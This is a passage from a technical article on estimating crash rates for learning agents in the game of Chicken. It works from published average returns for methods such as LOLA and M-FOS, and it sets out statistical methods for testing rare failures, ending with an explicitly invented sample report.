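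Gallego and colleagues also use level-k reasoning, in which a player expects its opponent to be one level below it. If a level-0 player swerves in Chicken, a level-1 player goes straight, a level-2 player swerves, and so on. Two players at odd levels would crash because each expects the other to swerve. Another version of the agent weighs several models of the opponent and updates the weights as it plays.

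An expanded version of the paper compares this approach with POLA and two other methods, MBOM and LOQA. MBOM also models opponents at several levels of reasoning, while LOQA tries to shape opponents that it models as softmax Q-learners. LOQA's results may depend heavily on the training run. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce its published behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma. They succeeded in one of three runs with the paper's settings and in none of three with the released code, so they left LOQA out of their Chicken tournament.

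## Reading crash rates out of average returns

Few researchers count crashes, so most of the crash rates given so far for trained agents are inferred from average returns. This method works very well with some payoff tables and badly with others.

### When two averages fix the crash rate

Together, the two players receive 2P in a crash, 2R when both swerve, and T + S when only one does. If T + S equals 2R, every crash-free round has the same total, so only crashes can lower the combined average. With V₁ and V₂ as the players' average returns per round, the crash rate is

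c = (2R − V₁ − V₂) / (2R − 2P).

The formula doesn't assume that the players act independently, and it gives the crash rate for whichever rounds the averages cover.

The payoffs that Lu and colleagues use (T = 1, R = 0, S = −1 and P = −100) meet the condition. Every crash-free round sums to zero and a crash costs the pair 200, so

c = −(V₁ + V₂) / 200.

A player that never crashes can't average below −1 in this game, so a single average below −1 is enough to show that some crashes happened.

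*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) includes figures that can be used to check the formula. Its "Baby Chicken" game has the same payoffs except that a crash pays −3. At the mixed equilibrium, each player swerves with probability 0.666 and averages −0.334. Squaring the probability of going straight gives a crash rate of 11.2%. The formula, with 6 in place of 200, gives 11.1%, and the difference is due to rounding.

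### The M-FOS tournament

Lu and colleagues paired four methods with each other and with themselves: naive learning, LOLA, M-FOS and M-MAML. M-MAML learns a good starting policy in advance and then updates it like a naive learner.

The M-FOS network has one hidden layer of 256 units. It takes in both players' current policies and outputs M-FOS's own next policy. Lu and colleagues trained it once with PPO and once with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best of many randomly altered networks, and reported the better result. The paper lists a discount factor for its two repeated matrix games but none for Chicken, which suggests that the agents played single rounds and that each policy was a single probability.

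All methods except M-MAML started from random policies. Each score covers 10 repetitions of the 100 updates, with a batch size of 4,096. That makes about 41,000 pairs if every item in a batch had its own random start.

The scores below come from the paper and its appendix. The crash rates come from applying the formula to these scores, and their ranges allow for rounding in the published scores.

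| Pair | Published scores | Derived crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two LOLA agents | −85.96 | 86.0% |
| Two M-MAML agents | −0.15 | 0.145–0.155% |
| Two M-FOS agents | −0.01 | 0.005–0.015% |
| Two naive learners | −0.0 | Below 0.005% |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.97 and −1.03 | 0.025–0.035% |
| M-FOS (PPO) and LOLA | −0.94 and 0.87 | 0.03–0.04% |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) and LOLA | −0.94 and 0.91 | 0.01–0.02% |
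| M-FOS with a learned start and LOLA | 0.5 and −1.5 | 0.45–0.55% |
| M-FOS (PPO) and M-MAML | 0.85 and −1.11 | 0.125–0.135% |
| M-FOS (genetic algorithm) and M-MAML | 0.86 and −1.08 | 0.105–0.115% |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.94 and −0.97 | 0.01–0.02% |
| LOLA and M-MAML | 0.40 and −0.42 | 0.005–0.015% |
| Naive learner and M-MAML | −0.27 and 0.27 | Below 0.005% |

For pairs that use the same method, the paper gives one score, which the table treats as the average for both players. This assumption hardly matters for LOLA, because the crash rate would have to be between 85.8% and 86.1% even if −85.96 were only one agent's score. It matters more for M-FOS, where the crash rate could be as high as 1% if −0.01 were only one agent's score.

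Two LOLA agents crashed far more often than any other pair in the table. With every other method, LOLA crashed in about half a percent of rounds or fewer. Lu and colleagues report that after one update against most random policies, LOLA goes straight with high probability. A partner that adapts gives way, but another LOLA agent also goes straight, so the two crash.

Two M-FOS agents playing each other crashed in more than 90% of rounds in Lee and colleagues' tournament. That tournament used different payoffs and a different game length from Lu and colleagues' experiment, and its M-FOS agents had trained only against naive learners. Lu and colleagues started training with naive partners and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents, so their agents had met partners that didn't give way.

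### A better score with more crashes

In the ordinary version of the experiment, M-FOS had to start from a random policy. After its first update, LOLA went straight, and M-FOS mostly yielded, scoring −0.94. When Lu and colleagues let M-FOS learn its starting policy too, its score rose to 0.5.

Despite that improvement, the agents crashed more often. The combined score fell from −0.07 to −1.0, and the derived crash rate rose from about 0.035% to 0.5%, roughly fourteenfold. M-FOS gained more from making LOLA yield than it lost in the extra crashes. LOLA's score of −1.5 reflects those crashes, since yielding in every round would have earned it −1.

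The size of the increase depends on which rounds the scores cover, which the paper doesn't specify. M-FOS trains to maximise its total return over all the updates, so the scores could be averages over learning, but they could also describe the final policies.

Two random policies crash in 25% of rounds on average. If the scores were averaged over 100 rounds, including the first, when both policies are random, that round would add 0.25 percentage points to the crash rate, and two naive learners would score about −0.25 each. Their published score is −0.0, so the ordinary scores must exclude the random start. The average either begins after the first update or covers only the end of learning.

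The scores with a learned start seem to include it. Suppose M-FOS always goes straight and LOLA's random first policy goes straight half the time, then swerves for the other 99 rounds. The first round earns M-FOS −49.5 on average and LOLA −50.5. Averaged over all 100 rounds, the scores are

M-FOS: (−49.5 + 99) / 100 = 0.495

LOLA: (−50.5 − 99) / 100 = −1.495

These values round to the published 0.5 and −1.5. The match is unlikely to be a coincidence, though it doesn't prove that the agents played this way.

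If this reconstruction is right, the fourteenfold increase comes from comparing different sets of rounds. Adding the random start to the ordinary experiment would raise its crash rate from 0.035% to about 0.28%, and learning the starting policy would then not quite double that rate. Leaving the first round out of both experiments would reverse the comparison, because in the reconstruction M-FOS and LOLA never crash after that round. Lu and colleagues published their code, so a researcher could settle the question by logging the crash probability at every update.

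### Why LOLA crashed here and swerved in another study

Lu and colleagues give the formula for the exact version of LOLA. In *COLA*, that version swerved with the same payoffs and the same spread of random starting policies.

One possible explanation is that the code behind the M-FOS paper uses the first-order version, which did crash in *COLA*. The code may not match the printed formula, which appears to contain a misprint. The formula takes the gradient of the partner's payoff with respect to the LOLA agent's parameters instead of the partner's parameters.

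The learning settings also differ:

| Study | Learning rate | Look-ahead rate | Two exact LOLA agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| *COLA* | 0.5 | 0.5 | Swerve |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 1, if the same as the learning rate | Crash in 86% of rounds, if the code is exact |
| Levi and colleagues | 0.1 | 25 | Crash |

The last row shows that exact LOLA is not safe at every look-ahead rate. Levi and colleagues tested it with a crash payoff of −100 and call the self-play result a catastrophe. They attribute this to LOLA approximating a Stackelberg strategy, the best choice for a player whose opponent will see that choice and make its best reply. In Chicken, this means going straight and expecting +1. When both players do this, each gets −100 instead, and Levi and colleagues call the difference of 101 the "arrogance penalty".

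The one-parameter calculation from the section on agents trained together doesn't resolve the conflict. Suppose two exact LOLA agents each start with a 50% chance of going straight, and both rates are 1. Each predicts that the other will swerve almost every time and raises its own chance of going straight to 56%. After ten updates they crash in about 77% of rounds. With both rates at 0.5, as in *COLA*, the calculated crash rate still passes 70% within ten updates, whereas *COLA* found swerving.

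The number of updates might explain part of the difference. In this model, identical agents keep behaving identically, but unequal ones can come to behave differently. With both rates at 1, if one agent goes straight 99.3% of the time and the other 95.3%, one update cuts the second agent's chance of going straight to about 20%, and the next cuts it almost to zero. Random starts make the agents unequal, so a pair that crashes early in learning may have settled who swerves by the end. Those early crashes would count in an average over learning but not in a score for the final policies.

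The word "swerve" may also cover two outcomes, because an average near zero fits both mutual swerving and pairs in which one agent yields.

Levi and colleagues proposed a remedy called WelFuSe, in which an exact LOLA agent learns over several episodes whether to maximise its own reward, the lower of the two players' rewards, or the equality between those rewards. When two of these agents played each other, they stopped pursuing only their own reward and avoided the catastrophe. Against a naive learner, a WelFuSe agent went back to maximising its own reward and did as well as ordinary exact LOLA.

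### When the averages don't fix the crash rate

If 2R is larger than T + S, a low average can come from crashes or from rounds in which only one player swerves. For a combined average V = V₁ + V₂, the highest possible crash rate is

(2R − V) / (2R − 2P),

which assumes that both players swerve in all the other rounds. The lowest is

(T + S − V) / (T + S − 2P),

which assumes that one player yields in all of them. If this is negative, the lowest possible rate is zero.

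With Hutter's payoffs of 40, 30, 0 and −30, an average of 20 for each player is consistent with any crash rate from 0% to 16.7%. Two players can average 20 without crashing if they take turns yielding, or if different players yield in different training runs. They can also average 20 by crashing in one sixth of rounds and both swerving in the rest, since (1/6)(−30) + (5/6)(30) = 20.

The range of possible crash rates is narrower when crashes are common. If both players average −20 in this game, the crash rate must be between 80% and 83.3%. It is therefore easier to confirm a high crash rate from average returns than to rule out a moderate one.

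The spread between training runs can help distinguish between outcomes that give the same average return. Hutter gives 19.94 ± 4.02 for two exact LOLA agents with a look-ahead rate of 10, where the margin is two standard errors over 100 runs. This implies a standard deviation of about 20 between runs, the same as if a player scored 40 in half the runs and 0 in the other half. The standard deviation would be zero if every run had the same one-sixth crash rate and both players swerved in all other rounds, but about 22 if the players crashed in every round of a sixth of the runs and both swerved in every round of the rest.

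Even so, the mean and spread don't quite rule out crashes. Suppose the agents always crash in 5% of runs and both swerve in 35%, while the player goes straight alone in 27.5% and yields in 32.5%. The player's mean return and standard deviation are both 20 again. Both players' returns for each run would distinguish these cases, because a run with returns of 40 and 0 can't contain a crash. Hutter avoids the problem by plotting the probabilities of all four outcomes.

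Even when the formula gives an exact crash rate, it doesn't show how the crashes are distributed. The score of −85.96 for two LOLA agents could mean several things:

| What the pairs do | Crash rate | Standard deviation between pairs' scores |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of pairs always crash and the rest never do | 86% | About 35 |
| Every pair goes straight independently, each player 92.7% of the time | 86% | 0 |
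| Every pair crashes for the first 86% of its updates and then stops | 86% over learning, 0% at the end | Close to 0 |

The last row is possible only if the score averages over learning. The comment that LOLA goes straight against *most* random policies suggests that the starting point matters, which would make the first row more likely. But the paper gives no spread for this score, so we can't confirm this from the average.

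The remedy depends on which pairs crash and when. If only some trained pairs crash, a researcher could test each pair and discard those that do. Discarding pairs wouldn't help if they all crash at the same rate. If the crashes happen only during training, the finished agents would be safe with each other, but anyone who let them learn in a real setting would face many crashes first.

Averaging over opponents hides even more. Nearly all of LOLA's crashes in the ordinary tournament come from games against one opponent, but its mean score across all four opponents, about −21, could suggest that it crashes in a fifth of rounds with each of them.

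### How severe and mild crashes affect the average

Average returns can reveal even rare crashes when the penalty for crashing is very large. With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, one crash in 1,000 rounds lowers each player's average by about 0.1. Scores printed to two decimal places are therefore enough to distinguish a crash rate of 0.03% from one of 0.04%. Detecting that difference by counting crashes in sampled test games would take a very large number of games.

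Crashes are much easier to miss when they cost little. The documentation page *Chicken* describes a repeated version of the game, from a software library called MASA, with default payoffs of T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0. Here one crash in 1,000 rounds lowers an average of 2 to 1.998, which still rounds to 2.00. All the payoff tables below satisfy T + S = 2R, so the recovery formula works for each of them, but rounding limits its precision:

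| Payoffs | Combined reward lost in a crash | Error in the crash rate when both scores have two decimals |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 200 | ±0.005 percentage points |
| *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* | 14 | ±0.07 percentage points |
| Baby Chicken | 6 | ±0.17 percentage points |
| *Chicken* | 4 | ±0.25 percentage points |

How much crashes lower an average return depends on the reward that researchers report, which may not reflect the real harm. If Lu and colleagues had reported rewards clipped to the range from −1 to +1, two LOLA agents with the same behaviour would have scored −0.86 instead of −85.96. That looks no worse than the −0.94 that M-FOS earned by yielding to LOLA, even though the two LOLA agents crashed in most rounds and M-FOS and LOLA hardly ever did.

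Discounting also affects the calculated crash rate. Researchers often give later rewards in a repeated game less weight, and the formula then gives later crashes less weight too. With a discount factor of 0.96 per round, a crash in the first round counts about 2.2 times as much as one in the twentieth. Agents that crash early and then settle would therefore have a discounted crash rate higher than the share of rounds that end in a crash.

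The formula also fails when rewards depend on anything besides the four outcomes. A time penalty or a bonus for reaching a target changes the total reward for crash-free rounds, and in Melting Pot a crash can earn the same reward as no encounter.

MASA's Chicken environment avoids all these problems. It labels each crash as unsafe and records a cost of 1 for it, separately from the reward, so the average cost per round equals the crash rate whatever the payoffs. If the software records a cost for both players in the same crash, a researcher should use one player's cost or average the two, because adding them would count every crash twice.

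## Deciding how many test games are enough and what to report

A researcher who counts crashes directly has to decide how many rounds to play and how many pairs of agents to train. Playing more rounds improves the estimate of how often each trained pair crashes, but the researcher has to train more pairs to estimate how often the learning method produces a pair that crashes.

### What zero crashes proves

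If the true crash rate is p and the rounds are independent, the chance of playing n rounds without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 rounds without a crash, the bound is 0.3%.

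The same equation gives the number of crash-free rounds needed to rule out the mixed equilibrium:

| Payoff table | Crash rate at the mixed equilibrium | Crash-free rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | 25% | 11 |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 11.1% | 26 |
| Hutter | 6.25% | 47 |
| Lu and colleagues | 0.01% | 29,956 |

With Lu and colleagues' payoffs, two agents at the mixed equilibrium would have a 90% chance of playing 1,000 rounds without a crash. A crash-free test of that length is therefore almost no evidence that one of them has learned to yield.

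Researchers use the same arithmetic to test other AI systems. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that it takes 299 trials without harm to rule out a 1% harm rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests reinforcement learners, accepts 90% confidence instead of 95%, so about 45 episodes without a failure are enough to rule out a 5% failure rate.

A single crash raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. The formula assumes that n was fixed in advance, so a researcher who uses the results to decide when to stop needs a method that corrects for this. That includes anyone who follows the suggestion in *CORE-RL* to add episodes as long as certification still seems feasible. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computer networks, avoids the problem by registering its analysis plan beforehand and using a pilot to set the sample size.

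### Rounds are not training runs

Suppose a researcher trains ten pairs, and each plays 100 games of 20 rounds without a crash. The naive-learner test in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* is the same size. With no crashes in 20,000 rounds, the average crash rate of those ten pairs is below 0.015% at 95% confidence. But the sample contains only ten training runs, so at the same confidence level, the chance that a new run produces a pair that crashes could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26%.

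| Training runs, none with a crashing pair | 95% upper bound for a fresh run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

Whether a bound of 14% is low enough depends on the purpose of the test. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) got this bound when it checked an AI evaluation system for false alarms and found none in 20 components. The paper had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand, so the system passed.

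Even the 0.015% bound assumes independent rounds, which is doubtful when agents remember earlier moves. Counting whole games is safer. If 1,000 games pass without a crash, the upper bound on the share of games with a crash is 0.3%.

The test can also miss pairs that rarely crash. In 2,000 rounds, a pair that crashes in 0.15% of rounds has a 95% chance of crashing at least once, but a pair that crashes once in 10,000 rounds will usually go unnoticed. Spreading the same 20,000 rounds over 100 runs would lower the bound for a fresh run to 3%, but the researcher would have to train ten times as many pairs, and 200 rounds per pair would reliably detect only those that crash in at least 1.5% of rounds.

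When crashes do occur, dividing the total number of rounds by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent rounds. *GYROval* (2026), a language-model benchmark, gives the standard formula for the design effect, 1 + ρ(m − 1), where m is the number of rounds per run and ρ is the correlation between rounds from the same run. If every pair either always crashes or never does, ρ is 1 and the 20,000 rounds are equivalent to only ten independent rounds. If eight pairs never crash and two play Hutter's mixed equilibrium, ρ is about 0.05 and they are equivalent to about 200.

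*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports runs and episodes separately. In one task, an agent controls traffic lights, and a certain sequence of moves worsens congestion for the rest of the episode. Fifty deep Q-networks, each from its own training run, triggered this in 41.3% of their combined test episodes, but only 24% of the networks did so in most of their own episodes. With another method, none of the 50 agents did, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0–7.1% for the chance that a new run would. The upper limit is slightly higher than the 5.8% in the table because the interval is two-sided.

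The results also depend on when a researcher freezes the agents. In the paper's other task, 39 of 50 deep Q-networks fell from reaching a goal in at least 90% of episodes to 20% or less at least once during the last 20 of 501 tests. A researcher should therefore choose when to test before looking at any crash rates.

Many papers leave out the numbers needed for these calculations. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022) found that 71% of the 75 papers in its main set reported the number of independent runs, but only 35% reported the number of evaluation runs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

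### Choosing how to test

**Calculate the crash rate exactly if the game is small enough.** If both agents remember only the previous round, their opening probabilities and their responses to each of the four outcomes determine the chance of a crash in every later round. Suppose each agent goes straight half the time in the opening round, after a crash and after a joint swerve, and otherwise repeats its last move. Until the roles are settled, each round has a 25% chance of a crash and a 50% chance of settling them. The expected number of crashes per game is

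0.25 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 0.5,

which is 2.5% of 20 rounds. One game in three contains at least one crash.

This also works for a neural network that sees only the previous round, because it has just five possible inputs. For the naive language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, five prompts per model would have given the exact probabilities, including those of illegal answers.

If there are too many possible inputs, the researcher has to play test games. It helps to record each agent's probability of going straight in every round, multiply the two probabilities, and average the products, rather than just count crashes. If two agents each go straight 1% of the time, this method shows their 0.01% crash probability after a single round, while it would take about 10,000 rounds to see one crash.

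If exploration is off and nothing else in the game is random, 100 games between the same two Q-learners will be identical, so one is enough. Agents trained with PPO usually choose moves at random according to their policy, so the researcher should test them once with random choice and once with each agent always taking its most likely move. An agent that goes straight 40% of the time in the first test would never go straight in the second.

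**Intervals are best calculated by resampling whole training runs.** The bootstrap draws as many runs as the experiment has, allowing repeats, and recalculates the crash rate. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) uses this method. In cross-play, pairings that share an agent are not independent, so the researcher should resample runs and rebuild the matrix from them. If a run is drawn twice, matching its two copies recreates a pair that trained together, which doesn't belong in the cross-play average.

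The bootstrap fails when no pair crashes, because every resample then gives a crash rate of zero. In that case, the researcher should use the exact bound from the table. If each run has a one-in-ten chance of producing a crashing pair, 35% of ten-run experiments will have no crashing pairs.

Estimates differ on how many runs the bootstrap needs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that ten were enough for the median and the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) recommends at least 100 for comparing algorithms. The lower figure is little help here, because the median and interquartile mean would both be zero if two of ten pairs crashed and the rest never did.

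**Researchers should decide how to treat illegal moves and unfinished games before testing.** *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* left out illegal moves, which made up about 1% of all moves and would affect between 1% and 2% of rounds. Counting all of those rounds as crashes would raise the naive learners' crash rate from below 0.07% to between 1% and 2%, close to the 2.0% expected at the mixed equilibrium. Reporting the rate both ways shows how much this choice changes it.

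### Measuring the worst runs

An average crash rate doesn't show whether many pairs crash occasionally or a few crash constantly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst results, such as the worst 10%. Chan and colleagues apply it separately to training runs and to repeated games played by the same trained agent.

Suppose two methods each produce 20 pairs with Hutter's payoffs, and one player yields in every round without a crash:

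| | Every pair crashes in 5% of rounds | One pair always crashes, 19 never do |
|---|---|---|
| Average crash rate | 5% | 5% |
| Average payoff per player | 17.5 | 17.5 |
| Crash rate in the worst 10% of runs | 5% | 50% |
| Average payoff in the worst 10% of runs | 17.5 | −5 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the methods. But in a single-round game between two fixed agents, CVaR gives no information beyond the crash rate, because the crash rate already determines how many of the worst results are crashes.

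Chan and colleagues define CVaR as the average of all results at or below a cutoff, which can include too many results when many are equal. In the second column, the cutoff for the worst 10% is 20, the payoff of the 19 pairs that never crash. All 20 pairs fall at or below it, so the formula returns the ordinary average of 17.5. The table instead reports the average of the two lowest results.

One player's payoff can also be a misleading measure of the worst runs. With Hutter's payoffs, an agent that always yields earns 0, so a player's lowest-scoring runs may be ones in which it yielded and nobody crashed. Using the pair's crash rate or combined payoff to identify the worst runs avoids this problem.

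### Searching for rare crashes

Importance sampling makes rare crashes happen more often in testing and then corrects for the change. The researcher picks moves with altered probabilities and weights each result by its original probability divided by its altered one. The estimated crash rate is the sum of the crashes' weights divided by the number of trials.

Two agents that each go straight 1% of the time should crash in 0.01% of rounds. If the test makes each agent go straight 50% of the time, they crash in 25% of trials, and each crash has a weight of (0.01/0.5)² = 0.0004. Multiplying 0.25 by 0.0004 gives the correct rate of 0.01%. It would take about 300 of these trials to get a standard error of 10% of the true rate, compared with about a million ordinary rounds.

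In this example, multiplying the two probabilities directly would be easier. Importance sampling is more useful in long games with many possible histories, but the weights become harder to control because they multiply from round to round. If the test used 50% in all 20 rounds, a game with one crash and 19 joint swerves would have a weight of about 75 million. Such games account for most of the true crash risk but would almost never appear in the test, so the estimate would usually be far too low. It is better to pick one round at random, play normally until then, change the probabilities only in that round, and count only a crash there.

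The researcher also needs to know which starting conditions to test. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict which ones would make an agent fail. Their finished agents rarely failed, so the network learned from data collected earlier in training, when failures were more common. They tested it on simulated driving, where failure meant hitting a wall, and on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing.

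| Episodes needed | Ordinary testing | With the failure predictor |
|---|---|---|
| To find one failure, driving | 1,000 | 5 |
| To find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |
| To estimate the failure rate, driving | 11,000 | 750 |
| To estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The first two rows show medians over five agents. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. When Uesato and colleagues tried to pick the safest of 50 humanoid agents, ordinary testing found no failures in 36 of them and so couldn't rank those 36.

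The method assumes that finished agents fail in similar ways to earlier versions. In Chicken, this assumption could be wrong if early crashes happened because both agents tried to go straight, and later ones because an agent misread the other's move, which it rarely did.

More recent methods have been tested mainly on language models. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, found that a model's errors on simple maths problems often came from a few particular numbers in the question. By concentrating on those numbers, they needed up to 156 times fewer model calls than with ordinary sampling. Failure rates differed by a factor of up to 2.4 among models that were all more than 99.9% accurate.

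Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied rare events caused by a model's own random choices, which is closer to two trained agents crashing by chance. They altered the model's weights to make an event more likely, then corrected the estimate for the change. For one group of events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, this was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the training of the altered model. But the estimates were still rough. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller of their two models, errors at the 95th percentile averaged a factor of about 16 (1.2 orders of magnitude).

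A small weighted sample can also contain less information than its size suggests. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, used importance sampling for 50 trials of a real robot arm, but because the weights were uneven, the trials gave only about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. They estimated the original policy's failure rate at 11%, with an interval from 6% to 17%.

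A researcher can also train a partner to cause crashes. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, warn that such adversaries often learn to sabotage themselves when the game is not purely competitive. Their method allows only partners whose behaviour would be optimal against some possible player. This restriction rules out neither action in one-round Chicken, because going straight and swerving are each the best reply to the other. It matters more on a grid, where it would exclude a partner that abandons its own target to ram the other agent.

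A search like this finds bad pairings but doesn't show how common they are. The researcher should also replay the worst pairing in new games, because the highest of many noisy crash rates is likely to be an overestimate.

### A sample report

In this invented example, a researcher trains 20 pairs of deep Q-networks on 20-round games of Chicken. Each network takes only the previous round as input, and ε falls from 1 to 0.1 during training.

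With exploration off, in 11 of the 20 runs the first player always goes straight and the second always swerves. In 7 runs, the roles are reversed. In the other two, both agents start by going straight, then swerve after a crash and go straight after both swerve, so they crash every other round. If only one of them swerves, both repeat their last move.

| Outcome | Self-play, exploration off | Self-play, ε = 0.1 | Cross-play, exploration off |
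|---|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 5.0% | 7.2% | 20.5% |
| Only the first player goes straight | 55.0% | 51.7% | 40.2% |
| Only the second player goes straight | 35.0% | 33.7% | 18.2% |
| Crash | 5.0% | 7.4% | 21.0% |

| Item | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs (T, R, S, P) | 40, 30, 0, −30 | – |
| q* and crash rate at the mixed equilibrium | 25% and 6.25% | – |
| Crash rate over all training rounds | 11.9% | 10.1–14.6% |
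| Self-play crash rate, exploration off | 5.0% | 0–12.5% |
| Self-play crash rate, ε = 0.1 | 7.4% | 4.8–11.4% |
| Runs whose pair crashes, exploration off | 2 of 20 | 1.2–31.7% |
| Self-play crash rate in the worst 10% of runs, exploration off | 50% | – |
| Cross-play crash rate, exploration off | 21.0% | Roughly 13–27% |
| Worst cross-play pairing | 100%, in 77 of 380 pairings | – |
| Illegal moves and unfinished games | None possible | – |

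The interval for the share of runs is an exact binomial interval, and the others come from resampling runs. With exploration off, the agents' moves are fully determined, so one game per pairing is enough. The self-play rates at ε = 0.1 are exact calculations, so the researcher would need more training runs, rather than more test games, to narrow any of the self-play or cross-play intervals.

The self-play crash rate of 5.0% is close to the 6.25% expected at the mixed equilibrium, but none of the pairs plays that equilibrium. The average payoffs, 22 for the first player and 14 for the second, are consistent with any crash rate from 4% to about 17%. If the researcher had trained only ten of these 20 pairs, chosen at random, they would have had a 24% chance of missing both crashing pairs and reporting a self-play crash rate of 0%.
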